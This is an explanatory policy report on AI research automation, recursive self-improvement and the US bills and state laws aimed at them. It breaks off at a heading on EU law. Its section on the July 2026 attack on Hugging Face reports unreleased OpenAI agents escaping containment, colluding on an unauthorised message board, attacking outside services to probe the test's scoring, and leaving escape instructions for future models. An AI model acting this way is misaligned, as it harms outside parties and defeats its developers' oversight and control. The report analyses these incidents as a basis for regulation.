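# Mandatory disclosure of AI research automation and the regulation of recursive self-improvement

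## What recursive self-improvement is and why lawmakers are considering it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do more of the building. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could do the same, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, which dates the line to 1964). For decades this was a thought experiment. It reached legislatures in 2026 because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now use those models to do part of the work of building the next ones.

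Toner and colleagues reported on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held for company researchers, officials and academics. The participants disagreed widely about how fast and how far AI would take over AI research, but the discussion supported two worries. People would follow less of the research, and so would have fewer chances to catch faults in new models. And if progress sped up, companies, governments and the public would have less time to respond to each new capability. Some observers do not see this automation as especially novel, and compare an engineer using an AI coding tool to someone who has switched from paper to a spreadsheet.

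### One turn of the research cycle

Much of the work behind a frontier model consists of small investigations, each meant to make training cheaper or the trained model better at something. They all follow roughly the same steps. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write and run code and work for hours without a person typing each instruction, have taken over some of these steps but are barely used for others. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a detailed account of the company's own practice, based on the company's own evidence.

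At Anthropic, senior researchers decide which problems to work on and which ideas get computing power. The company reports that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still falls well short of theirs.

The next stage is design, which means deciding what to vary, what to hold fixed and what result would count as success. People and AI share this work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents received an open problem in AI safety (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one). The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

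AI agents wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. An engineer sets the goal and reviews the result. That review has become a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, the principle in computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Agents also do most of the work of running experiments, including repairs. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. The whole process took about two hours.

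Analysis is harder to assign. People still decide which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment by returning to moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing the model only the work up to that point, and asking it for the next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's nearly two times in three. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about one time in five. Another copy of Claude judged both tests. The model seems useful for catching wrong turns, but not able to replace a researcher who is making good choices.

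Finally, researchers use the changes that worked to train the next model. AI models help by filtering training data and grading answers. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where one company employee said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models. People still decide whether and when to start the training run. Researchers then repeat the cycle, using the new model to work on the next round of questions.

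METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as research assistants, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

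### Automation, full self-improvement and explosion

Public discussion often conflates three ideas. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do any amount of AI research and development work. It is already happening, and everything in the cycle above is an example. Recursive self-improvement is full when the cycle no longer needs people. Anthropic describes such a system as capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says it has not built one. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that the cycle would make progress accelerate sharply.

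Full self-improvement would not necessarily cause explosive progress. Suppose a model takes twelve months to build, and each new model doubles the research its developer gets done in a month. If every improvement is as hard as the last, the next model takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole infinite series fits within two years. If every improvement is twice as hard as the last, each model takes twelve months and progress does not accelerate, even with machines doing all the work. Computing power would also limit real cases, because experiments need chips no matter how capable the system designing them is.

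Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the same question in terms of a feedback loop. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. He asks whether that feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress with computing power held fixed. Davidson read METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress, since developers could run short of data, or gains in checkable fields such as mathematics might not carry over to messier work.

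AI can also accelerate research while people are still running it. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Six months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the gain. Human researchers were directing the work throughout this period.

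Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had just won a seat in Congress, cited METR's findings as a reason to slow the process down. The article defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to contribute significantly to its own progress. It has already arrived under that definition but not under Anthropic's, so a statute that used the phrase without choosing between the two could cover every frontier developer or none.

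### Why release is the wrong trigger

Developers often deploy a new model internally, for work inside the company, before they offer it to anyone else, and they never offer some models at all. For AI research automation, internal deployment matters more than external deployment because the agents doing the research are often the company's newest.

METR learned that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. 80,000 Hours says they were better than any model the public had seen, and The Indian Express identifies unreleased models as the systems behind the acceleration. A rule that required developers to publish safety tests when they release a model would not have covered any of the three. Under such a rule, a developer could build several generations of models, each with help from the one before, without having to publish any safety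 tests until it released one.

Outside measurement has the same gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who charts only Anthropic's public models can reasonably see one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The case for sustained acceleration depends on the internal models. IFP likewise notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend, while benchmarking by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Differences between the two sets of tests may explain some of the discrepancy.

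Models can also cause harm before they are released. IFP reports that in July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models.

Developers largely decide what the public learns about this. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves legislators relying on METR's judgement.

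Several lawmakers say they want to act because of this lack of information and the fear of losing control. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* quotes Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, as saying that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast developers were automating AI research. But President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not rush. By late November, though, Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of New York Times reporting, described a growing will to regulate in both parties, with bans on recursive self-improvement among the proposals.

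### Disclosure duties, research limits and pauses

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to report specified information to the public, a regulator or both. IFP recommends that Congress impose one on frontier developers, who would have to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research but could continue the research itself.

A research limit prohibits, caps or sets conditions on AI research automation itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

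A pause halts the development of more capable AI, whatever methods developers use. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The differences are clearest for a developer that wants to train a much larger model using only human researchers. It would have almost no automation to disclose, and a research limit would not affect it, but a pause would stop it from training the model.

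"Pacing", a common term in the debate, means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development by slowing or redirecting work without necessarily stopping it. IFP calls the term vague, which is partly fair, since many policies would fit under it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### From company papers to bills, June to December 2026

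Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027.

- June: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, with internal data on Claude's share of the work.
- July: more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers sign Pacing the Frontier, a letter that asks the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development.
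- 23 July: House members introduce the Frontier Act, on audits of AI developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act, on shutting systems down; WLRN lists both.
- 29 August: Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announce the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a measure for voluntary federal tracking that MeriTalk describes as introduced.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for a slower pace in his first essay on the subject, which Trump dismisses two days later.
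- 23 September: Sanders and Casar unveil the bill they had announced on 3 September, the date and proposal appearing also in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
- 28 September: Representative Ro Khanna announces that he plans to introduce a ban on recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*; Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, gives its name as the Human Control Over AI Act.
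- Early November: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 5 November: METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic.
- 30 November: Amodei sets out five principles for legislation, among them a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait of its own, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes.
- December: Sanders calls AI a national emergency and says that he will revive his bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

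## Deciding whether a rule is justified

The proposals made since June 2026 rest on much the same argument, although their sponsors seldom set it out in steps. AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which may make AI progress faster. Faster progress could outpace both safety work and regulation, and people will oversee less of the research as machines do more of it. Competition keeps companies from slowing down alone, and the companies hold most of the evidence on these points.

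Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. If they think that the automation of AI research is real and that the companies know far more about it than anyone else, they have a decent reason to want a reporting rule, even if they consider the rest speculation. The case for banning recursive self-improvement depends on nearly all of the claims.

### Is automation advancing?

In the July letter, company employees claimed that frontier developers are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that governments should respond by building the option to "pace" it. They gave no specific justification for any of these claims. In the IFP assessment *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined each claim separately. They found some empirical support for the first. The other two rested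 more on qualitative arguments, which they could neither measure well nor rule out.

They divided research ability into software engineering and "research taste", meaning the judgement to pick experiments worth running. The evidence on engineering is good. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. Fist and colleagues say this length doubles roughly every seven months, which is the long-run figure from METR's January 2026 update. The same update gave a doubling time of about three months for the period since 2024. The evidence on taste is thinner, and much of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

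METR used a simple model to extrapolate such trends and estimated that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of full automation by 2028. Neither date deserves much weight. The company dates are partly targets, and a count of tasks can mislead because the last one per cent may be the work that delays everything else. But legislators don't need a date to accept that automation is advancing, which nobody in this debate seriously disputes.

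### Why experts disagree about acceleration

It is much harder to tell whether automation will speed up progress. Toner and colleagues describe a private, day-and-a-half workshop where the organisers asked participants where automation might lead, which indicators would distinguish one path from another, and what policies might be worth having. Participants repeatedly misunderstood one another, and the organisers attributed this to different ideas of how research works.

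Some participants imagined AI taking over more and more of the research, with the productivity gain rising from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold as faster research overcame each obstacle. In a second scenario, automation goes just as far, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off. Other participants expected people to keep certain jobs, such as planning whole research programmes or running data centres, which would limit the rest of the work to a human pace. Another view was that research keeps creating new kinds of work that machines cannot yet do, in which case progress could be very fast with people still central to it.

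New data may not settle whether AI progress will be fast or slow, because people can read the same evidence differently. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees limited general ability, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that the developer will soon fix. When AI takes over a new set of research tasks, the second person sees a sign that progress will continue, while the first thinks the easy tasks are running out. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

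The workshop took place well before METR's work inside Anthropic, so its participants had less evidence than is now available. They broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation, but they did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

### The feedback model

Forethought, a research organisation, makes the disagreement more precise by treating AI research as one case of the general mathematical question of when a positive feedback loop accelerates. The answer depends on how many times output doubles when the total input so far doubles.

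The output here is software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. The input is cumulative research effort, all the research done on the problem to date. Let r be the number of doublings of efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative effort. If doubling cumulative effort would double efficiency, r is 1.

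Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. That pushes towards acceleration. But the next doubling also costs more, because cumulative effort has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r) and has to grow by that factor again. Dividing the gain by the extra cost gives the change in the growth rate:

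2 ÷ 2^(1/r) = 2^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and more time if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, which is a little faster than the historical pace.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | × 1.15 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 23 months |
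| 1 | unchanged | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | × 0.84 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 44 months |

At r = 1.25 each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and at r = 0.8 about 19 per cent more. Taken literally, the r = 1.25 case fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, so something outside the model would have to stop the process first. A fairly small difference in r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from the evidence they had that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

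### What limited computing power does to the model

The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research, which may be wrong because experiments also require chips. If a developer had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, they would have to wait a long time to run experiments on its cluster.

To allow for this, let k be the number of doublings of research effort that one doubling of efficiency yields. The simple model has k = 1. The growth rate is multiplied by 2^(k − 1/r) with each doubling of efficiency, so progress accelerates only if r × k exceeds 1. In the fast case, where r = 1.25, progress is steady if a shortage of computing power lowers k to 0.8. If k falls to 0.6, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, even though AI systems still do all the research. If experiments and thinking are strict complements, so that more of one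 is useless without more of the other, k falls towards zero as thinking becomes plentiful. The loop could then produce a burst of rapid progress and stall.

It is unclear how much limited computing power would slow automated research. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate, from changes in relative prices, how far research labour can substitute for experimental computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. The stock of chips also grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. However, some algorithmic improvements only help in very large training runs. If most future improvements are like that, an automated laboratory could have to wait years for the hardware to use the excellent algorithms it discovers.

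### An estimate of the loop's strength today

Research is not fully automated, so the practical question is whether the partial loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and colleagues at several universities built a series of models to answer it. Each model treats AI progress as a network in which one quantity feeds another. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity rises when the quantity feeding it rises by one per cent. Multiplying the strengths around a loop gives the strength of the loop. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if capabilities would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute.

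The main estimate multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, r, which is set at 1. The second is the response of capabilities to efficiency. A regression of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, on training compute puts this at about 6.5. The third is how much an extra index point raises a developer's research effort. There was almost no direct evidence for this number, so the calculation finds the value needed for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have needed to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 per cent to meet this threshold.

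A rough estimate of the gain developers get is lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. In the notation above, r × k is at most about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not currently self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening.

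That is only moderately reassuring. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth more. The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, which comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in one stage of training. A more recent estimate for the whole process, which Cunningham and colleagues also list, is tenfold. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they estimate developers are getting. But if the productivity gain is also lowered to twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the 9 per cent falls to about 4 per cent, back below the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on numbers that frontier developers could look up but outsiders have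 to guess. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one of these, the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

A developer's progress can also speed up a great deal without becoming self-sustaining. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is consistent with a feedback loop that would fade if the company stopped adding chips. The doubling may matter to a regulator even if it would not sustain itself.

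### From faster research to public danger

Faster AI research inside a company does not by itself harm anyone outside it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have economic value elsewhere. AI learns fastest where it can check its answers easily, as in coding and mathematics, so self-improvement could speed up in those fields while most other work changes slowly. Some workshop participants found it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected long delays while developers gathered data in each new field or waited for physical trials. Toner and colleagues note that such a lag could leave time to make policy.

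The lag would give little protection where the narrow skills are themselves dangerous, and skill at writing code is close to skill at breaking into computers. Fist and colleagues worry most about fields where attack is easier than defence. In cybersecurity, defenders given early access to a new model can use it to find and patch weaknesses, and the US government has a 30-day early-access programme. Biology has no quick equivalent of a patch, and existing models outperform human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare in both fields.

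In the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball (2026) describes what he calls the "bearish" case for automated research, in which noticeably better models arrive every one to two months, where they had been arriving every three to four. At that rate, a 30-day head start for defenders would cover half to all of the time between one model and the next. If a legislature needed two years to pass a statute, a dozen or more models would be released in that time. But even Ball's bearish case assumes acceleration, and it leaves out the plateau that many participants in the CSET workshop expected.

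The claim about oversight depends less on speed. People could in principle check everything that AI researchers do, but Toner and colleagues report that company staff already struggle to understand fully what their models produce, and that more automation would mean fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them. This would be true even at r = 0.8, because a company whose research is slowing down can still lose track of how its models came to be the way they are.

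Advocates overstate the role of competition more often than any other link in their argument. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even if the developers dislike the consequences. The incentive is real, but companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait in November. These interruptions were too short to show whether a company could hold back for a year while its rivals went on. The defensible claim is that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which grows the longer the slowdown lasts.

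The best supported claim is that the companies hold the evidence. Toner and colleagues give three reasons why voluntary disclosure is patchy, none of which requires bad faith: collecting good data takes effort that nobody rewards, the data may be commercially sensitive, and a company seeking investment has an incentive to release whatever suits its story.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Advocates of regulating recursive self-improvement often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack when its agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to the incident report it published in August.

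METR's separate investigation, also published in August, described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

The agents in this incident were taking a test, not building a successor, and slowing AI research would not by itself have fixed the test's containment. A rule against recursive self-improvement would probably still have allowed the test, as would a waiting period before a new model may help with research. The incident is good evidence that an unreleased model can do serious harm outside the company developing it, and that the company may be slow to notice. Fist and colleagues point to other incidents reported by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute,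 so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

Fist and colleagues mention one reported incident that is relevant to self-improvement. An OpenAI model, also during cybersecurity testing, reportedly left instructions for future models on escaping the company's containment. It is still unclear where the instructions were and what they contained. If the reports are accurate, a model with the same tendency and a real part in training its successor would have far better means of passing something on. This is a reason to monitor what models do when they take part in research, though it is weak evidence that the danger has already arrived.

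The incident supports requiring companies to report serious failures of internal models, whatever the models were doing at the time. If the requirement covered only "AI research automation", a company could plausibly argue that it didn't apply to a hacking test.

### Objections to acting

Automated research might make AI safer. In the Anthropic safety project, the AI agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in five to seven days. If AI can do safety research that well, a limit on automation could hold back work meant to protect people. Fist and colleagues take this concern seriously, and include safety research among the areas to which they would redirect resources if automation became dangerous. However, the experiment had a numerical score, which many safety problems lack. An agent can also raise a score without solving the underlying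 problem, and subtle errors in a model's safety research might be discovered too late. The potential loss of safety research is mainly an argument against a blanket ban, and gives little reason to oppose a duty to report.

Another objection is that if one country slows its developers, other countries may catch up, and less careful developers could end up controlling the same technology. Fist and colleagues test any near-term policy by whether it systematically disadvantages more cautious companies or countries. A limit that binds only American companies fails that test unless something offsets it, such as a large lead in chips or an agreement that other governments can verify. Disclosure raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Publishing in detail how a company automates its research would help competitors copy it, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting much of METR's evidence.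 Reporting the sensitive parts only to a government agency would reduce that problem, if the agency can keep secrets.

Ball questions the competence of regulators rather than the aim of regulation. He acknowledged in February 2026 that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, and no requirement to test AI systems engineered by other AI systems. But he opposed creating such rules then. He doubted that officials could design any of them well, and thought that trying would probably make existing practice worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them, so rules written early would soon be out of date.

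Ball's argument is partly persuasive, because methods for controlling AI agents change within months, and a statute that prescribed one of them could oblige companies to keep using it after a better one appeared. But he offers no evidence that standards would leave companies less safe than their own choices do, and he wrote five months before the attack on Hugging Face, when those choices looked better. His argument also has less force against rules that don't prescribe technical methods, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, which officials can set without knowing how to contain an agent. Ball himself proposes that independent experts verify what the companies claim.

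Some people who expect an explosion think it has not started. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Ball that AI was then speeding up research by less than 50 per cent overall, and that the dramatic change would come at around full automation. If so, there may still be time to collect evidence before deciding on limits, but perhaps little warning before that time runs out.

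### What uncertainty can justify

Ball calls uncertainty "the most salient fact for policymakers". People on every side of the debate would agree, but they draw opposite conclusions from it, so it helps to ask what would have to be true for each kind of rule to be justified.

Let p be the chance that automation leads to a dangerous acceleration, H the harm that a limit would prevent in that case, and C the loss the limit would cause, mostly by delaying medicines, discoveries and growth. The limit is worth having if p × H is greater than C. Estimates of p vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and practised forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would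 be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are forecasts of different events, and neither is a forecast of harm. H and C are even harder to estimate.

A disclosure duty can be justified without those numbers. Its burden is roughly the same whether or not the explosion comes, and much smaller than that of holding back research. The duty is worth having if what companies report could change a later decision, which is more likely the less anyone knows now. In the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, a few figures from inside the companies would do much to show whether the loop is near its threshold. The case for disclosure therefore rests mainly on two of the best-supported claims, that automation is advancing and that the companies hold the evidence. The case for limits also depends on the contested claims about acceleration and harm, and on some confidence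 that officials can write a limit that works.

There are two good objections to mandatory disclosure. The first, from the CSET workshop, is that disclosure may produce many reports but no agreement if both sides can explain away any new figure. This is a real danger for general measures of progress, but less so for facts that matter under every theory, such as how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones or whether an agent has escaped from a test. The second objection, from Toner and colleagues, is more practical: companies that now talk fairly freely to officials might send everything through their lawyers once disclosure becomes compulsory.

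The other reply is that evidence could arrive too late. In the r = 1.25 case, software becomes 32 times as efficient in 23 months. An annual report would cover that process once or perhaps twice, and a legislature that began drafting after reading it would finish too late to affect the outcome. This is a serious argument for frequent reports and for working out limits before they are needed. Fist and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which experts would set thresholds in advance and resources would move to safer uses once a company crossed one. They add that early preparation matters politically, because a government caught by surprise may resort to whatever measure is easiest to adopt, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

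Fear of delay can also justify an immediate limit if the harm is irreversible and large enough. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI could kill everyone does not need a high p to justify one. But a very large H raises the value of any measure that might help, including a general pause, safety research and better security at the companies, so it is not enough to show that a limit on automation is the right measure. The advocate still has to show that the limit would lower the risk, and would not simply move the research to a less careful company or another country.

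## What existing laws already require

A new rule on AI research automation would add to duties that frontier developers already have. California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act. All four address internal deployment to some extent, but most of their duties begin only when a company releases a model.

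### Which companies the state laws cover

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the template for the other two. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

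Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and put all its computing power into building a system that could improve itself would not have to write a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of its internal models. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would also have excluded this laboratory. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns.

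New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws apply to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so they can cover a developer based in California.

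### What the public sees and what officials receive

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company manages risks from internal use, such as a model evading its oversight. The company must also publish a transparency report on each new model when it deploys it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, not counting outside testers, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps internal.

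Section 22757.12(d) separately requires a large developer that assesses whether its own use of a model could lead to a catastrophe to send a confidential summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York has the same duty, but the developer must agree on any other schedule with the regulator (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the American and European rules and found the California and New York laws the most explicit about internal deployment.

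These summaries are the nearest thing in American law to a disclosure duty on AI research automation, but they could easily leave the subject out. SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

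- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include faster research. Even a company whose progress had doubled in speed, as METR estimated Anthropic's had, could lawfully omit the speed-up from its summary to California, unless the company itself had assessed the speed-up as adding to one of those three dangers.

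Few people would read the summary, because the Act exempts it from public records requests and restricts it to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year, but only on incidents. The Act also lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Legislators deciding whether to limit AI research automation might therefore never see the most relevant documents. An August 2025 draft of the Act may have made more of this information public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) includes the heading "Internal use assessment publication" in its outline of that draft.

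The safety framework may be the stronger tool, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all included thresholds for automated AI research in theirs. A company that crossed its threshold and ignored the safeguards it had promised could be fined. But it could also change those safeguards, since the Act requires only that it publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

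### Incidents and penalties

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The deadlines matter less than the definition. In California an incident counts if it involves:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to death or injury;
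- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face qualifies. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, only the last item could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out of their environment without deceiving anyone, or that they did so during a test. A regulator could answer that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not evasion of the company's controls. If the attack did qualify, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour rule would have moved the deadline to 23 July.

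Fines in California can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

### Does the EU Act reach models used only inside a company?

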